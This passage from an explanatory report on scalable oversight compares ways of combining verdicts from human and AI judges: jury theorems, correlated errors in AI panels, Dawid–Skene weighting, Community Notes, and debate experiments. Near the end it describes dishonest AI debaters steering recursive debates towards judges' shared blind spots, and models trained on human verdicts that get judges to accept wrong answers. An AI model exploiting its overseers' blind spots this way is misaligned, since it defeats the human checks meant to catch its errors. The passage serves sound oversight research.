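Experts might still be able to check the explanation in pieces. If it has 50 steps, specialists judge each one correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are right about all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Somebody would also have to check that the steps fit together. AI debaters could help by pointing to the step most likely to be wrong, if a person can judge it.

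A clinical trial could show whether the drug works without anyone understanding why. It would test the AI's prediction but not its explanation, because a drug can work for reasons other than the ones given. Some plans are also too dangerous to try before anyone has checked the explanation.

Developers could still test whether readers understand the AI's explanation. But the answer key would have to come from the AI, so readers could score well even if the explanation they had learned was wrong.

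Authority is the one role that does not require judges to know the answer. A patient can decide whether to take an experimental drug that nobody fully understands, and a representative group could decide whether to let an AI carry out a plan that no expert can check. The group would need to know which parts of the explanation experts had verified. By the reasoning in *Montgomery*, a doctor should tell a patient that no expert can confirm why a drug is supposed to work, because a reasonable patient would probably think that significant.

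## Combining the judgments

A developer who shows the melanoma explanation to seven doctors gets seven verdicts but has to make one decision. The classic argument for letting the majority decide is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right with probability *p*, and knowing one judge's mistakes doesn't help predict another's, the chance that at least four of seven are right is:

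P(majority right) = Σ C(7, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7

Here C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of seven. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, less often than any single judge. Adding more judges moves the majority's accuracy towards 100% in the first case and towards zero in the second.

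Training a model on people's verdicts can lead judges to accept most of its wrong answers. After Wen and colleagues trained a model this way, judges accepted 65% of its wrong answers on one reading task. If seven such judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would reject only 20% of those answers, while a single judge would reject 35%.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is the theorem's less realistic assumption. Suppose 80 of every 100 explanations are ordinary, and each judge assesses about 85% of those correctly. The other 20 contain a fluent falsehood, and each judge assesses only about 10% of those correctly. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of seven judges is correct for about 99% of the ordinary explanations but almost none of the fluent falsehoods, or 79% of all explanations. Adding more judges cannot raise that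 total above 80%.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use a formula that captures this effect. If *K* judges each err with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is:

variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

When ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so the share of wrong judges settles near ε and a majority of good judges is almost always right. When ρ is 1, all the judges err together and the variance is the same as for one judge. In the example, ε is 0.3 and ρ is about 0.43. The variance is 0.21 for one judge and 0.107 for seven, compared with 0.03 if the seven judges' errors were independent. It can never fall below 0.09, however many judges are added.

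The same quantities show how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

For the seven judges in the example, the answer is about two.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use several AI models as a panel, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three datasets. In two, the models decided whether one sentence made another true, false or neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two accounts of what had happened. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people.

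| Dataset | Best single model | Vote of nine | Shortfall from independent voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI (two accounts) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 7.6 |

The average correlation between two models' errors on the first dataset was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above 2.6. The fact that some items are hard for everyone explained little of the gap between nine and 2.2.

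Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagree about, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings that only a minority of people chose. A developer without an answer key doesn't know which model is best, so a panel can protect them from choosing a bad judge even if it doesn't beat the best one. On the first dataset, the vote scored 4.5 points higher than the nine models' average of 67.5%, which is the expected score of a model picked at random.

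Smaller models gave a similar result. Laddha and colleagues had 16 of them check solutions to problems against a reference answer. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. The panel took three times the work and gave about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824.

Using several copies of one model helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of small Qwen models on one test, so seven copies would provide barely more information than one. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models matched a separate judging model's confident wrong answer in 82 of 83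 cases.

Kohli's estimates for people were higher, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges depending on the dataset. People also share errors, but these results suggest a developer would gain more from adding people than from adding similar AIs.

### When everyone agrees

Shared errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

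Agreement among judges can be a bad sign. *When consensus acquits* studies a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. The paper argues that such a rule can make sense wherever the same outside influence might have swayed all the judges.

Suppose half of an AI's explanations are true, and seven judges each independently accept 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The exception is the 5% of false explanations that exploit a weakness all seven judges share, which they all accept.

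| Vote | Chance if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Odds that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 for accepting | 21% | 5.0% | about 4 to 1 |
| 6 to 1 for accepting | 37% | 0.034% | about 1,080 to 1 |

The dissenting vote is reassuring because it rules out the shared weakness, assuming that weakness fools every judge every time. If it fooled each judge 90% of the time, the odds would be about 9 to 1 for a unanimous vote and 19 to 1 for a 6–1 vote. The developer still shouldn't reject every explanation that all the judges like, since even in the table most of those are true. But it would make sense to check some of them by another method, such as a biopsy, and not only the explanations that divide the judges.

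### Two majorities and a contradictory verdict

Judges who make no mistakes can still produce an inconsistent result when they answer more than one question. Suppose an explanation passes only if it is accurate and clear.

| | Accurate? | Clear? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

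Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that the explanation is accurate, that it is clear, and that it fails a test that requires only accuracy and clarity. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that changing the voting threshold cannot remove the problem in general. No rule can accept every consistent combination of verdicts, treat all judges alike, decide each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always give a complete and consistent result.

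A developer therefore has to give up one of these conditions. The judges can vote only on accuracy and clarity, with the developer working out from those votes whether the explanation passes, or they can vote only on whether it should pass. The choice affects which mistakes get through. Suppose three judges each answer each question correctly 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

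| Explanation | Passes if judges vote on each property | Passes if judges vote on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear | 61% | 49% |
| Inaccurate but clear | 17% | 11% |

Voting on each property approves more good explanations than voting on the result, but also more false ones. A developer who most fears approving a falsehood might therefore prefer voting on the result, but would then have no record of whether the judges rejected an explanation for being false or for being hard to read.

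Having experts judge accuracy and testing patients to measure clarity also avoids the contradiction, because each property then has only one verdict. However, this drops the condition that all judges count equally.

### Five rules applied to the same scores

Most rating forms give everyone the same question, so the aggregation rule has to account for differences in expertise. In a hypothetical panel, 80% of the judges are novices and 20% are experts, and they score two explanations from 0 to 1. A simple but false explanation gets 0.9 from novices and 0.2 from experts. A dense but true one gets 0.5 from novices and 0.9 from experts.

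| Rule | Simple and false | Dense and true | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all judges | 0.76 | 0.58 | False |
| Median judge | 0.9 | 0.5 | False |
| Average of the two group means | 0.55 | 0.70 | True |
| Experts only | 0.2 | 0.9 | True |
| Lowest group mean (worst-group rule) | 0.2 | 0.5 | True |

The mean favors the false explanation only because the pool has so many novices. If experts made up more than about 36% of the pool, the mean would favor the true one. A developer can therefore change the result by recruiting a different mix of people, without changing anyone's opinion or the published rule.

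The median has a different advantage in that a few malfunctioning judges can't move it far. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that a single corrupted AI judge can shift the mean by any amount. For example, if one of ten judges scores out of 100 by mistake and returns 95 instead of 0.95, the mean rises by more than 9 points on a scale with a maximum of 1. The median would barely change. But the 80 novices in the earlier example are not malfunctioning, and a rule that ignores outliers will ignore the experts who disagree with them.

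The worst-group rule gets this example right because the experts are the group most unhappy with the false explanation. It fails when the most unhappy group is mistaken. Suppose 5% of the judges wrongly believe that a biopsy makes melanoma spread, and they compare an explanation that correctly advises a biopsy with one that wrongly advises waiting to avoid spreading the cancer.

| Judges | Share of pool | True explanation | False explanation |
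|---|---|---|---|
| Other novices | 76% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Experts | 19% | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| People who think biopsies spread cancer | 5% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all judges | | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Lowest group mean | | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The worst-group rule now picks the false explanation, although almost everyone prefers the true one, because it effectively gives 5% of the judges a veto. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, and a small group's average can be low by chance.

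The rule is safer when every group's answer counts as evidence, such as when judging whether low-literacy readers understand a drug label, but it would be a poor way to decide whether biopsies spread cancer.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists judges' limited expertise and people's conflicting values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. Giving experts more weight helps with limited expertise, but it would be a strange way to settle conflicts over values.

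### Estimating who is reliable

When the judges are there to supply evidence, in Coyne's sense, the developer would like to give the better ones more weight. But measuring how good they are seems to require an answer key. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene offered a way around this in 1979, using anesthetists' assessments of patients. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges:

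1. Take the majority verdict on each explanation as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each judge accepts explanations that seem true and how often they accept ones that seem false.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each explanation is true.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest case, each judge is equally reliable on true and false explanations, and a judge who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a judge who is right 90% of the time accepts an explanation, and two judges who are each right 60% of the time reject it. If the explanation was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the odds that it is true are now 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the more reliable judge outweighs the other two.

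The method treats judges' errors as independent once the true answer is known, so a shared mistake can badly distort its results. Suppose that 60 of 100 explanations are true, 20 are clumsy falsehoods and 20 are fluent falsehoods. Eight novices and two experts all accept the true ones and reject the clumsy ones, but only the experts reject the fluent falsehoods. The first guess counts the fluent falsehoods as true, so the method rates the novices as 100% accurate and the experts as 80% accurate. The reverse is true, and repeating the steps reinforces the error.

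A developer can reduce this risk by including explanations whose accuracy is already known, for example from a biopsy. This cannot help much if every judge makes the same mistakes. Kohli found that even with access to the correct answers, the Dawid–Skene method and a simpler weighting scheme closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

Known answers can also be used to correct a bias directly, without choosing between judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, describes AI judges assessing feedback that 14 language models wrote on 366 faulty programs. The judges approved feedback too readily. The researchers used about 200 hours of human checking to estimate this bias and subtract it, which reduced the largest error to 1.2%, half that of the best panel. This kind of correction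 improves an estimate of how often a model is right, but it doesn't show whether the feedback on a particular student's program is wrong.

### Choosing a jury and predicting its verdict

Dawid and Skene's method uses the data to determine whose opinion counts, whereas *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose. The system learns from a large dataset to predict how each judge would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance six patients and six dermatologists. The system draws matching judges from the dataset, predicts each one's verdict and combines the predictions. It repeats this for many juries so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw of 12 people.

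Gordon and colleagues built the system to classify toxic comments, where the people a comment targets may deserve more say. They asked practitioners to design juries, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. That figure measures how much the choice of jury matters, but not whether the new classifications were better.

The main benefit is openness, because a company has to state what share of the seats each group holds, such as half for patients, and anyone can ask what would happen if patients held a third. The main danger is that the jurors never see the item, since the system only predicts their verdicts. The ecological fallacy study described earlier found that people's demographic traits barely help to predict their labels, so the system needs enough past verdicts from each person. Its predictions will also be least reliable for explanations unlike any in the dataset, and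 those are the explanations for which a developer most needs real judges.

On a question of fact, choosing a jury has the same problem as taking the mean, because the result depends on who is included. A jury of nine novices and three experts would probably approve a simple but false explanation, while a jury of three novices and nine experts would probably reject it. The developer can disclose the jury's composition, but still needs a reason to think that a jury with that composition will judge accuracy correctly.

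### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses another approach. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. A note needs support from raters who usually disagree with one another before X shows it to everyone. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik and colleagues, 2022), named after an earlier version of the feature, describes the model that predicts the rating *r* that user *u* gives note *n*:

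r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average level of ratings, and *i_u* is how generously the user rates. The numbers *f_u* and *f_n* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program infers this scale from patterns in the ratings; users are not asked about their politics. If a user and a note are on the same side, *f_u* × *f_n* is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The term *i_n* is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint. Under its main rule, X shows a note if *i_n* is above roughly 0.4.

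Suppose μ is 0.3, nobody is unusually generous, and 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 while 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The 80 all rate the first note 1, and the 20 all rate it 0. Everyone rates the second note 0.8.

| | Mean rating | Note's viewpoint, f_n | Note's appeal, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that one side likes | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note that both sides like | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two notes have the same average, but only the second passes. The real program also penalizes large values, and it penalizes *i_n* more than the viewpoint terms, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

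The rule could favor the true explanation when applied to the novices and experts. If the program placed novices at −1 and experts at +1, the simple false explanation would score 0.25 and the dense true one 0.40, regardless of the number of novices. But the program divides raters in whatever way best explains their ratings. On a political subject, it might divide them by party, and novices from both parties could then outvote the experts. If a fluent false explanation appealed equally to both parties, their agreement would raise its score.

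The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen, Desai and colleagues examined 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccination and found about 97% of them accurate. The sample contained only notes that had passed, and people could often check these by following a link, so the result is only weak evidence about claims that no rater can check.

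The rule also leaves many cases undecided. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported that more than 90% of submitted notes had never reached the public. That may be acceptable for a social network, but an overseer who has to approve or reject an AI's plan needs a decision. A developer could send explanations that lack cross-group support to experts.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

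All these rules combine verdicts that judges have already reached. Judges could also hear arguments first, or talk to one another before deciding. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as open questions whether pooling judges, weighting them by confidence, or letting them discuss their views would improve AI training.

Carro and colleagues tested all three on accuracy, with 507 people and ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. About half the people began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. In the supersonic example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had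 funded exploratory research and concluded such flights were not viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements for three rounds, and people chose again. Some then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Others discussed it with two AIs that took opposite sides. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
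|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3 | 57.6 | n/a |
| Majority of three people | 43.1 | 62.5 | n/a |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three people | 45.8 | 65.3 | n/a |
| Discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two AIs | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The gains from debate in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the changes in the last two rows are not. Debate corrected many more people than it misled. Of those who judged alone, 20.7% switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4.3% switched from right to wrong. But people who started with the false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time afterwards, up from 20.0%.

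Debate may also have helped people judge related statements. Another group read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the statement they had read about. With 89 people in that group, this result was not clearly better than guessing.

In a confidence-weighted vote, a judge who is 90% confident can outvote two who are 40% and 35% confident, because their confidence adds up to only 75. After the experiment, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but had not voted together. The weighted vote had the highest final accuracy, but it was right in only two more groups than a simple majority, 47 compared with 45. Accuracy rose by 19.4 points under both methods, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the weighting.

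Voting itself improves accuracy by about as much as the jury theorem predicts. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 65% of the time, so a panel that small cannot add much when its members are only slightly better than chance.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy after debate. People who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. After consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 although accuracy fell slightly. A developer who weighted those verdicts by confidence could therefore have given the most weight to people the consultant had misled. Confidence also rose among people who talked to one another, from 66 to 71, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

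### Panels of AI judges after a debate

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges and told some of them to hold the false general belief. On each panel, one side had a one-judge majority, and each side had it equally often. Panels made of copies of one model therefore started near 50% right answers. The table shows how discussion after the debate changed that percentage.

| Panel | Before discussion | After discussion |
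|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, consensus required | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Seven copies of one model, no consensus required | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven judges using a mix of models, no consensus required | 58.3 | 64.3 |

Forcing consensus reduced accuracy mainly in panels where most judges held the correct belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When consensus was required, more than half of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with about 5% of those in the majority.

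Majorities sometimes won over minority judges even when the majority was wrong. On panels made up of copies of the same judge, a minority judge with the correct belief was more likely to give up the right answer than one with the false belief was to adopt it. On mixed panels, the reverse was true. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among similar judges, but acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may simply have stuck more firmly to their instructions.

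Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any procedure. For mixed panels, accuracy was 63.1% with three judges and 64.3% with seven. Diversity seems to have mattered more, but the mixed panels used up to five models and the researchers also gave the judges different demographic descriptions, so either could have caused the gain. The researchers also didn't test a simple vote on a mixed panel, which might have done as well without any discussion.

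When copies of one model voted, accuracy rose slightly, but the gains could be due to chance. With three judges, it rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under confidence-weighted voting.

These AI judges may have had little to learn from a debate. Without an assigned belief, most of the larger models chose the right statement around 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. Debate helped some of the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues tested, so these results don't show that it is useless for AI judges in general. Specialists also hadn't verified the statements, though the researchers took the true ones from reliable sources.

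### Juries against an AI that looks for mistakes

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue for juries on different grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, dishonest debaters can win if judges make systematic errors, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk because its members have different weaknesses. If most jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves it, and adding similar jurors doesn't help.

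The danger is greatest in a recursive debate, where the debaters break a large question into smaller ones until a person can answer one directly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes this as a tree with human answers at its leaves. A dishonest debater can try to steer the argument towards a question that people tend to get wrong. The judge's average accuracy is then a poor guide to safety, because the question is chosen by the debater rather than at random.

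Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,000 questions and a single judge is reliably wrong about 50 of them. A dishonest debater needs to reach only one of those 50. If three judges each have 50 such blind spots, scattered independently, a majority will be wrong about only seven questions on average. With seven judges, the expected number falls to about 0.2, so there will usually be none. But if all the judges share ten blind spots, the majority will be wrong about those ten however many judges there are.

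Finding jurors with different blind spots therefore matters more than finding many. A dermatologist, a pathologist and a patient could be a better jury for the melanoma explanation than seven dermatologists, provided each question still goes to people who can answer it. If only one juror knows that harmless moles have an even pattern, the other two can outvote that juror.

Nobody has yet shown that such a jury withstands an AI trained to fool it. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for assigned statements, so they could not search for a claim that the whole panel would get wrong. A more demanding experiment would train debaters against a jury and have separate experts count the false claims the jury accepts as training goes on. It could also compare a mixed jury with one of the same size whose members are alike, to see whether diversity removes the jury's blind spots or only makes the AI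 take longer to find them.
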